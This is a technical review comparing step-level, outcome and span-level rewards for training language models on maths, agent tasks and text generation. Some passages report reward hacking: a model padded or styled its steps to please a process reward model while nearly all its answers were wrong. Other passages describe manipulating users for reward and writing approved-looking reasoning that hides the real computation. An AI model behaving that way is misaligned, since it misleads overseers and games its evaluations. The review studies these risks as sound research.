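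To test the labels directly, researchers could find the first error in each of the same wrong solutions using GPT-4 and, separately, using rollouts. The same model could then write replacement steps for both sets of labels, with the same loss and number of pairs. To test separately whether confining the update to one step matters, researchers could use GPT-4's labels only to decide which complete solutions to train on. If that worked as well as Step-DPO, the benefit would come from the information in the labels and not from where the update is applied.

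## Step-level rewards compared with final-answer rewards

Step scores have two main uses. A developer can use them to choose among many solutions that a model has written to a problem, which leaves the model unchanged, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the model. Most of the early evidence for process reward models comes from choosing among solutions, so it doesn't settle whether these reward models are good for training.

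Training exploits a reward model's weaknesses far more than selecting among samples does. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of wrong solution, picking the best of 1,860 samples can make any particular solution at most 1,860 times as likely. Training has no such limit, and over thousands of updates a model can start to write things the reward model has never seen. But selection needs only one total score per solution, so it doesn't test whether giving each step its own credit helps a model learn.

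### Right answers and right reasoning on GSM8K

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of solutions with a right answer that contain a wrong step. To measure trace error, people judged 200 right-answer solutions per model.

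In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. Because the answer is right, this solution counts only towards trace error.

The most outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those with a correct final answer, and repeated this for several rounds. The most process-based model was trained to imitate the human solutions in GSM8K. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

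| Trained on | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar final-answer error rates, but the outcome-trained model made more reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. The estimates of these trace errors are imprecise. The outcome-trained model's rate of 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

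The last two rows suggest that step labels added little to selection, but the process reward model had step labels for only 1,560 solutions and started from the weights of the outcome reward model. The outcome reward model had also learned about steps without step labels. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

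They also used both reward models for training. The outcome reward model picked the best of 96 complete solutions for the model to imitate, while the process reward model picked the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn. When each trained model wrote a single solution, with no selection afterwards, final-answer error was 41.1% after imitating human solutions, 35.0% after further training on right answers, 34.4% with the process reward model and 31.2% with the outcome reward model. The process reward model was therefore somewhat worse for training, although it was slightly better for selection. With 1,319 test problems, the 3.2-point gap between the two after training could be chance.

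### Selection on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to select among solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. On 500 problems from the MATH test set, their large process reward model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time from 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number increased. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

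These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The process reward model was trained on PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing but wrong solutions. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as PRM800K.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. The large process reward model took the place of human labellers, and the same solutions received three kinds of label:

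- step labels up to the first error
- a whole-response label that was "correct" only if the large model accepted every step
- an outcome label from checking the final answer.

Small reward models trained on step labels, whole-response labels from a large model, or answer checking were each used to choose among 500 solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 training solutions per problem. Whole-response labels came second, clearly ahead of answer checking.

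The choice of baseline determines what the comparison measures. The earlier pencil response reaches 14 through two errors, so answer checking marks it correct, while the large model should reject it under both of the other labelling schemes. Compared with answer checking, step labels have two advantages: they expose faulty reasoning behind right answers, and they locate the first error. Compared with whole-response labels from the same judge, they add only the location. Step labels outperformed both baselines, and the second result is good evidence that knowing where the first error is helps a reward model learn.

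Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's whole-response labels the more relevant baseline, because wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer may be a bigger problem in MATH than in other domains. For a developer who has an answer key but no reliable judge, answer checking is the realistic alternative to step labels, and the gain from step labels would be larger against that baseline.

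"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes its apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. In its experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels pulled ahead as their number grew. This explanation is plausible, since its dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions, while Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560. But a large set of step labels doesn't guarantee better selection, since the reward model trained on PRM800K did not beat a majority vote in the Qwen team's comparison.

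### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

The best-known argument against step-level rewards in training is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero succeeded without them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how this model started from a pretrained model and learned to reason with rewards only for the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The team placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

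The team tried process reward models early in the project but gave up on them, for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also leads to reward hacking, and keeping it up to date requires retraining, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

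Reward hacking and retraining are problems for any learned reward, including one for whole responses. In a final stage of 1,700 training steps, DeepSeek used its preference reward model for general requests only in the last 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. How hard it is to judge steps depends on the judge, and current models are much better than those of 2024. Defining a step is less of a problem for agents, whose separate actions provide natural boundaries.

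These objections apply to scoring steps with a learned model. A developer can still give each step its own credit by calculating it from final answers.

### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) modifies PPO, which trains a second network, the value network, to predict the chance of success from any point in a response. VinePPO removes this network and estimates the chance from rollouts, as soft Monte Carlo step labels do, normally using nine rollouts from the end of each step. A step's advantage is the change in the share of successful rollouts from the start of the step to its end, and every token in the step receives this value. The rollouts are used only to estimate advantages, not as training data.

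Suppose seven of nine rollouts succeed from the end of step 3 of the flawed pencil response, and none succeed after step 4 ("8 dollars off"). Step 4 has an advantage of −0.78. Steps 5 and 6 have an advantage of zero, because the success rate was already zero. GRPO would give the same negative advantage to every token in all six steps.

The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer updates for the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer for the larger, so it reached that accuracy 3.0 and 1.51 times faster on the same hardware. It also ended with higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and DPO-Positive.

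The comparison with PPO is unusually well controlled because both methods used the same starting models, problems, answer key and settings, which the researchers had tuned for PPO. VinePPO checks many more final answers, but the comparison of running times includes the time spent producing them. The result is strong evidence that assigning credit more precisely can improve training without step labels.

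It also helps explain why GRPO can compete with PPO. The researchers estimated the true chance of success at many points with 256 rollouts each, then tested whether PPO's value network could identify the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, the network did little better than chance. So PPO's step-level credit may have had little advantage over GRPO's equal credit because it was mostly wrong.

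An estimate from nine rollouts is also imprecise. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is 17 percentage points. VinePPO's estimates were still within 5 percentage points of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, presumably because success is nearly certain or nearly impossible at most stages of a solution. Most steps in the researchers' sample hardly changed the chance of success.

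The main obstacle to using the method on modern reasoning models is the amount of computation it needs. The experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If all steps are equally long, running nine rollouts from the start of each step generates about 30 times as much text as the original response when it has 6 steps, and about 450 times as much when it has 100. Larger steps would reduce the computation but make the credit less precise.

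### VeriGate

VinePPO can't help when no rollout reaches the right answer, because every estimate is then zero. This is common on hard problems. *VeriGate* reports that for 45.6% of MATH prompts, every response in a group from a 1.5-billion-parameter model was wrong, and that this share fell only to 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO training.

VeriGate uses a process reward model only for these prompts and trains on all others with ordinary GRPO. Its calculation resembles the step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, but it adds up the scores before normalising. To get a step's advantage, it sums the scores from that step to the end of the response, subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the sums.

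For example, a group might contain two wrong responses. The flawed pencil response has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The other goes wrong at its first step and scores 0.1 on all six steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, flawed pencil response | 2.55 | 1.56 | 0.57 | −0.42 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Advantage, response wrong from the start | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

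Training would encourage the three correct steps and discourage everything else, whereas GRPO would get no training signal from this group. But part of this pattern comes from position alone, because an early step's advantage is the sum of more scores than a late step's. Advantages therefore decline along a response even when all its steps are equally good.

The paper's headline gains over GRPO, about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, are averages of relative gains on six benchmarks. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two thirds of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model solved one more problem out of 30, which raised its accuracy from 6.67% to 10.00%, a relative gain of 50%.

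The tests with parts of the method removed are more informative. For the smaller model, average accuracy over the six benchmarks was 24.8% with GRPO, and it changed as follows when the process reward model supplied rewards:

| How the step scores become rewards | On every prompt | Only when all responses fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward per response | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate advantage for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

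Process rewards did worse than GRPO when applied to every prompt, whether each step had its own advantage or the whole response had a single reward. Both forms did better than GRPO when restricted to prompts where all responses fail. There, separate step advantages added only 1.1 points over a single reward per response, which is too little to be sure of on benchmarks this small. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the answer key whenever some responses were right and others wrong, and less from crediting particular steps.

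### Credit for agents

Equal credit becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Zhang cites a software engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the wrong call.

Agents have one advantage over models that write mathematical solutions, because different attempts at a task often pass through the same situation. In a household task, several attempts may reach the same closed fridge, and some open it while others walk away. An earlier method, GiGPO, compares the outcomes of such attempts to estimate a step-level advantage for each action, without extra rollouts or step labels. It relies on shared states, as does the theorem of Jia and colleagues. The comparison is noisy, since few attempts may share a situation, and two attempts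 that reach the same fridge may have done different things beforehand.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which mixes this step-level advantage with the usual advantage for the whole attempt. The proportions depend on how surprising the agent's response was, meaning how low a probability the model gave to its tokens on average. If c is the surprise of a response divided by the average surprise in the same attempt, the weights are

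λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

advantage = (1 − λ) · whole-attempt advantage + λ · step-level advantage

A response of average surprise has λ = 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising as average relies entirely on the step-level comparison. This weighting assumes that the model is more uncertain where it has a real choice between actions. A test of 64 decisions supports this assumption. Pairs of newly sampled responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising decisions and 10% of the time at the less surprising ones.

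The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form.

| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9% |
| Step-level only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA with weights shuffled within each attempt | 88.5% |

Used alone, step-level credit was no better than whole-attempt credit, but every tested mixture of the two beat both. Shuffling the weights removed most of GACA's gain, much as it did with the token weights of Hu and colleagues, so it matters which decisions rely on step-level credit. GACA's 3.8-point lead over the best fixed mixture is less certain, because it comes from one training run tested on 128 tasks and the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on validation.

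### Rewards from reference solutions

Developers can reward steps without a process reward model or rollouts if they have worked solutions to compare them with. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. Their step reward is the share of a response's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty if the response has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They used GRPO to train the model on this reward alone, on a final-answer reward alone, and on three mixtures of the two.

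| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |

The 10-point gap between the two pure rewards is large, but the step reward uses every line of a worked solution, while the outcome reward uses only the last number. The gap therefore doesn't show that the same information works better when it is spread over steps. Training the model directly on the reference solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did, would have been a useful comparison because it uses the same information as the step reward.

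Partial credit may explain much of the gain. If a weak model gets all five responses to a problem wrong, the outcome reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the step reward can still distinguish the responses because they usually match different numbers of steps. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 4.5-point drop in accuracy when the step reward had a weight of 10% could be due to a real conflict between the rewards or to variation between runs.

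The abstract reports that the step reward also improved the reasoning, but the detailed results conflict with this. On 45 test questions, the reasoning was valid in 10 responses (22%) after training on steps alone and in 18 (40%) after training on final answers alone, though with so few questions the difference could be partly chance. Training on steps alone also produced responses that differed more in length from the reference, by 6.49 steps compared with 3.64. The share of steps that matched the reference was lower too, at 64% compared with 77%, although the step reward was meant to increase it. The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps had the highest share of valid reasoning, at 60%, and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy.

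### How models exploit step scores

Reward hacking is easiest to see when two reward models score the same responses. *VeriGate* includes such a test on hard prompts. One model was trained with the product of step scores from Qwen-PRM, a process reward model, as its reward. Its responses averaged 0.51 under Qwen-PRM but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. Fewer than 2% of its answers were right. The responses were tidily organised into numbered steps and repeated stock phrases, so the model had apparently learned a style that Qwen-PRM scores highly.

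The model trained with VeriGate scored 0.20 and 0.14 on the same test, so Qwen-PRM rated its responses lower and Math-Shepherd rated them higher. But it got no more answers right, so this is weak evidence of better reasoning.

VeriGate also has a limited theoretical defence. The paper proves that a trick doesn't change the advantages if it raises all the summed scores c in a group by the same amount. But a trick that adds 0.1 to every step's score raises c by 0.6 at the start of a six-step response and by 0.1 at the end, so training would favour early steps and longer responses.

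How a developer combines step scores determines what a model can gain by exploiting them. Suppose the flawed pencil response keeps its step scores from the earlier example, and the model adds four harmless restatements, such as "there are 24 pupils", that each score 0.95.

| Rule for combining scores | Original response | With four restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.69 |
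| Product | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Summing or averaging step scores rewards padding, even when the final answer is wrong. Multiplying them slightly favours responses with fewer steps, so a model could gain by merging several steps into one. Taking the minimum avoids the padding problem but relies on a single score, so one misjudged step can give a correct solution a low score. The choice of rule may hardly matter for selecting among responses. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% accuracy with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. In training, however, the model can adapt its responses to whichever rule is used.

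Averaging step rewards also gives the model little incentive to remove its last few errors. If a model improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step on 100-step solutions, its average step reward rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. A reward of 1 given only to solutions with no errors would rise from 0.37 to 0.90 on average. GRPO's normalisation can magnify small differences in reward, but it also magnifies errors in the step scores.

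Requiring every step to be right has the opposite weakness, because a weak model would almost never earn the reward on a long problem and training would again lack a signal. This may be why partial credit helped the very small model on GSM8K. A developer could start with partial credit and require complete solutions once the model often produces them.

### The safety argument

Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues also favour step-level feedback for safety reasons. A model rewarded for results may reach them in ways its developers would not accept. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded when users report being satisfied, which could get more reward by gradually steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits when it happens, an action gets no extra reward if it later changes their preferences.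 Training would then not encourage such manipulation, though it would not prevent it.

The argument assumes that a step's reward reflects a judgement of the step itself. VinePPO and GACA calculate step-level credit from later outcomes, so an action that manipulates users into giving high ratings would still get credit for those ratings. These methods assign credit more precisely but keep the incentives of outcome rewards. VeriGate's sums have a similar effect when it uses the process reward model, because an early step gets credit for later steps' scores.

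Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that step-level feedback has a negative alignment tax because it also gave better results. They showed this for choosing among mathematical solutions, which is only weak evidence of how step-level feedback affects performance when used in training. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because wrong steps usually make a right answer less likely. When manipulation or deception improves the measured result, a developer may have to accept lower measured performance to avoid it.

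Step-level rewards could also make written reasoning less trustworthy. A labeller or reward model judges only the text of a step, and Uesato and colleagues note that this text need not match the computation inside the network. A model can therefore earn the same step rewards by reasoning well and writing down what it did, or by reaching its answer in some other way and writing steps that a judge will approve. The model that scored highly on Qwen-PRM had learned to write such steps even though almost all its answers were wrong.

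A developer who plans to read a model's reasoning for signs of deception has a reason not to reward how that reasoning looks. Outcome rewards put less pressure on its appearance, but they don't guarantee that it is honest or readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of training on outcomes, but it also received some rewards for how its reasoning looked. To make the reasoning easier to read, its developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the safety reward model scored the reasoning as well.

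### What current reasoning models use

Outcome rewards remain the usual choice when a program can check the result. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a single reward from an answer key or tests as common practice in mathematics and code, and call GRPO widely used. For writing, open questions and complex agent tasks, developers also use learned reward models and language models as judges.

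This describes the field as a whole, not the training of any particular 2026 model. Yang and colleagues' examples of success with checkable rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, are both older. A company could well use step-level rewards in part of its training, especially for agents. Research is moving in that direction. Of the 56 methods for assigning credit that Zhang counts between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 are wholly or partly for single agents, 21 are for reasoning and 4 are for groups of agents.

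## Highlighted spans and minimal edits

Step labels need text that divides into steps. A description of a photograph or a summary of hotel reviews may have several unrelated faults, such as an invented detail in one sentence and a dull paragraph further on, but it usually has no early mistake that spoils everything after it. Annotators can mark the faulty spans, and developers can turn the marks into rewards for parts of the text. A person or a model can also rewrite the marked spans, and developers can then train on a comparison of the two versions. A rewrite contains more information than a mark. Crossing out "8 dollars off" in the flawed pencil response locates the error, while replacing it with "9 dollars off" also supplies the right answer.

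### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu and colleagues tried the first approach in 2023, with models that are tiny by current standards. Their detoxification task had GPT-2 large continue web text that tends to provoke toxic output. Perspective, an existing toxicity detector, scored the results from 0 to 1. The whole-response reward was 1 minus the score of the complete output. The finer reward came after every sentence and measured how much that sentence had changed the score:

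reward for sentence j = toxicity(sentences 1 to j − 1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to j)

Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after three successive sentences. The rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, so the second sentence receives the largest penalty. They add up to −0.5, while the whole-response reward is 0.5. The whole-response reward is always 1 higher than the sum of the sentence rewards, so both methods rank complete outputs identically and differ only in where they assign the reward.

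This makes the task an unusually direct test of location. The most toxic of four outputs per prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text was also more fluent with sentence rewards. However, the researchers capped outputs at 48 tokens, tuned the settings separately for each reward, and used Perspective for both the training signal and the test score.

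The second task, long answers to factual questions, changed both the criteria for feedback and where it applied. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information. A T5-large model was trained on three rewards: +1 or −1 for relevance after each part of a sentence, +1 or −1 for accuracy after each sentence, and a completeness score at the end. Their weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. The baseline used one reward model trained on pairwise labels from the same workers.

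Annotators compared answers from fine-grained training with the baseline's on 200 test questions. They found the fine-grained answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred the fine-grained answers in 30.5% of cases (61 questions) and the baseline's in 24.5% (49 questions), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gains were clearer on the faults the rewards targeted than on general quality.

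The baseline was also weak. Its reward model picked the response that people preferred only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its own comparisons. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge a specific fault more consistently than overall quality. That is plausible, but it makes the second task better evidence for using narrower criteria than for labeling smaller parts of a response.

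Separate rewards also trade off against each other. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the model copied long passages from its sources. Without the accuracy reward, it gave short answers and invented facts. A developer can adjust the weights to get shorter or fuller answers, but has to rebalance them for every new task.

Training can also use marks without a reward model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) trains coding agents with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single texts marked good or bad. Annotators mark spans as positive, neutral or negative, and training makes positive spans more likely and negative ones less likely. For each span, the method sums the log-ratios of token probabilities under the trained model and the reference model, then compares the sum with a reference point. Each span covers everything the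 agent wrote in response to one user request, so these marks are often much coarser than step labels.

### Corrected image descriptions

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct hallucinations, meaning statements about an image that the image doesn't support, instead of only marking them. Annotators replaced the false parts of about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a model that answers questions about images. On average they changed 2.65 segments in a response of 64 words. Invented or misidentified objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20% and wrong numbers for 17%.

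The researchers divide the difference between two responses into three parts: the quality people care about, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. An ordinary pair mixes all three. A corrected response keeps most of the original wording, so nearly all of the remaining difference should be in quality.

They also changed DPO to concentrate on the corrected segments. Where DPO uses the log-probability of a response, their version uses

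(1/N) · [sum over unchanged tokens of log p + γ · sum over corrected tokens of log p]

with N = number of unchanged tokens + γ · number of corrected tokens, and γ = 5. If a response has 80 tokens and 10 are corrected, those 10 get 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

The trained model hallucinated less than Muffin. On a test of 146 prompts, people found at least one hallucination in 55.5% of its responses, compared with 74.7% of Muffin's. On a separate test of detailed image descriptions, the share of responses that mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 50.5% to 12.2%.

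The percentages for the 146 prompts correspond to whole numbers of responses, which makes it easier to see what each part of the method contributed:

| Training | Responses with a hallucination, of 146 |
|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 109 |
| Fine-tuning on questions about images with human answers | 95 |
| The same, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 84 |
| The same, then weighted DPO on the corrections | 81 |

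Half of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, which used no corrections. Most of the rest came from ordinary DPO on corrected pairs. The extra weight on corrected tokens accounts for only three responses, a difference well within chance. But for objects alone, fine-tuning made no difference, and the whole drop from 33.6% to 21.9% came from the corrections. The extra weight may add little because DPO on such pairs already cancels most of the text before the first correction.

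Yu and colleagues also replaced their data with about 2,200 ranked comparisons from another project. The model needed only about 200 corrections to reach a similar hallucination rate. But the corrections had two advantages besides precision. They included the right description, which a ranking never does, and they concerned responses from the model being trained.

### Pairs that differ in too many ways

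D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, make the same argument about general requests and call ordinary pairs underspecified. To fix this, they have a stronger model revise a response as little as possible, then use the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

Huang and Goyal turn this idea into a measure of pair quality. They compare the difference in reward between two responses with the distance between the texts. One measure of distance counts the token edits needed to turn one text into the other. Another is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model, because two texts can share few words and still be about equally likely. A good pair has a large difference in reward and a small distance between the texts.

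D'Oosterlinck's team tested revisions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 prompts and four sets of answer pairs. In the first set, GPT-4 Turbo revised the model's answers. In the second, it judged which of two answers from the model was better, and the third used judged answers from other models. The fourth was a control that paired the model's answer with one GPT-4 Turbo had written independently. This control matters because a revision differs from a judged pair both in being closer to the original answer and in containing text from a stronger model.

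The researchers trained on each set with several losses and measured the change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the best change among 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, and the proportion of distinct tokens that the paired texts share.

| Preferred text | Tokens in common | Best preference loss, June | Best preference loss, August | DPO, June | DPO, August |
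|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | +7.65 | +5.95 | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Better of the model's own two answers | 39% | +4.65 | +5.35 | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| Better of two answers by other models | 18% | +2.70 | +4.80 | +1.10 | +4.30 |
| Independent answer by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | −1.20 | +2.25 | −5.00 | −3.10 |

Revisions worked much better than independent answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred text in both cases, so access to a stronger model's text doesn't explain their advantage. The ranking reversed when models were trained simply to imitate the preferred texts. On the August questions, the best checkpoint then gained 5.05 points from independent answers and 2.70 from revisions. The benefit of revisions therefore seems to come from the contrast with the original.

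The advantage of revisions over the model's own judged answers is less certain. It depends on the loss, since judged pairs did better on both versions with DPO. Judged pairs also did better on AlpacaEval 2, with a best gain of 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for revisions. The researchers trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers, but they chose the best checkpoint using the same questions they report, which inflates every result. Averaged over checkpoints, the best gain on the June questions was 2.9 points for revisions and 1.6 for judged pairs.

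The revisions were also not very small, sharing only slightly more tokens with the originals than two separate answers from the model shared with each other. The experiment therefore tested moderately closer pairs and provides little evidence about minimal pairs that differ in a word or two.

The loss that worked best for revisions, APO-zero, addresses a second ambiguity, which is that the preferred response may not be good. If the preferred answer deserves 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6, and the model normally writes answers worth 9, making the preferred answer more likely would harm the model. With r⁺ and r⁻ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected texts, the researchers propose two losses:

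APO-zero = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-down = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

APO-zero makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, especially the rejected text, and suits a model whose own outputs are already better than the preferred text. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were generally better than Llama's own answers, so APO-zero was the natural choice. In these experiments, DPO eventually made both the preferred and the rejected text less likely.

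### From highlights to a chain of edits

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025) combines the two approaches. Annotators highlight text and give reasons, and the model does the rewriting. This means annotators don't have to write corrections, and the new text stays close to what the model would naturally write.

The responses came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered difficult requests about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. One request asked for a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Four annotators read two responses at a time, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons such as wordiness or misuse of the source, and chose the better response. The dataset covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. The highlights average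 about 80 words, so many are closer in length to a paragraph than a phrase.

The model then received its response with all the feedback and rewrote one disliked span at a time, from left to right. It could also change nearby text to keep the passage coherent. A response with five disliked spans produced five successive versions, each forming a preference pair with the one before it. The researchers compared these pairs with three alternatives: the annotators' A/B choices, the original paired with only its first edit, and the original paired with the final rewrite.

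Human judges made 263 comparisons of the trained models on 40 new prompts, and an automated judge made 2,898 on 138 prompts. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess.

| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised training on final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
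| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point gap between A/B choices and stepwise edits means that judges should prefer the model trained on stepwise edits about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because there were so few human comparisons. The automated judge found a gap of at least 207 points, so the advantage is probably real. The human judges' 22-point gap between full rewrites and stepwise edits corresponds to a preference of only 53%, and neither kind of judge found a significant difference.

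### What the highlights contributed

The results support CH-Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their method is better than A/B ranking. The results do not show that the gain came from marking the text precisely, because the two methods differ in several other ways.

First, the model trained on A/B choices was not trained on any rewritten responses. The other models were trained on responses improved through annotators' feedback, and full rewrites were often better than anything the model would have written on its first attempt. These models also had supervised training on the final rewrites before preference training. That stage alone did not improve the ratings (1377 versus 1383), but it could have made preference training more effective. Running the A/B comparison from the same starting point would have shown whether it did.

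The losses also differed, because the researchers tried four for each kind of pair and kept whichever did best on validation data. That was DPO for A/B choices and APO-down for everything else. This is a smaller concern than the missing rewrites, since it's a reasonable way to give each method its best chance.

There is also no test of how well the model could improve its responses without the highlights. The model was instructed to correct formatting and keep the text coherent at every step, so some of the improvement may come from these general edits. To measure the value of the highlights, the same model could rewrite its responses with no feedback, and again with one overall comment from the annotator. If the overall comment worked as well as the highlights, marking specific spans would have added little.

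Comparisons among edits suggest that variety and the total amount of improvement matter more than having a minimal pair. First edits are as small as any other single edit, but they address only the earliest disliked passage, and the automated judge rated them 182 points below full rewrites. A sample of stepwise edits of the same size, drawn from the whole chain, scored 167 points higher than first edits.

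DPO's gradient suggests one reason splitting a rewrite into steps might add little. Each middle version is the preferred text in one pair and the rejected text in the next. At the start of training, DPO pushes it up and down by the same amount, so these pushes cancel and leave only the push from the original towards the final rewrite. They don't cancel under APO-down, because its first update only pushes rejected texts down, so the argument can't fully explain the similar ratings here.

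CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on stepwise edits could degenerate catastrophically. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause because the paired texts are so similar. The intermediate versions may also be bad training examples. If an editor changes "8 dollars off" to "9 dollars off" in the flawed pencil response but hasn't yet corrected "45 − 8 = 37", the new version contradicts itself, although the pair labels it as an improvement. APO-down is designed to lower the probability of preferred texts as well, yet it worked. Its effect weakens once the probabilities have moved far from their starting values, so a limited fall may be harmless.

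### Time and agreement

Fully annotating two responses took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for an A/B choice alone, presumably because an annotator has to read both texts and find their faults before choosing. Wu and colleagues likewise found that marking one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers to the same question. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes.

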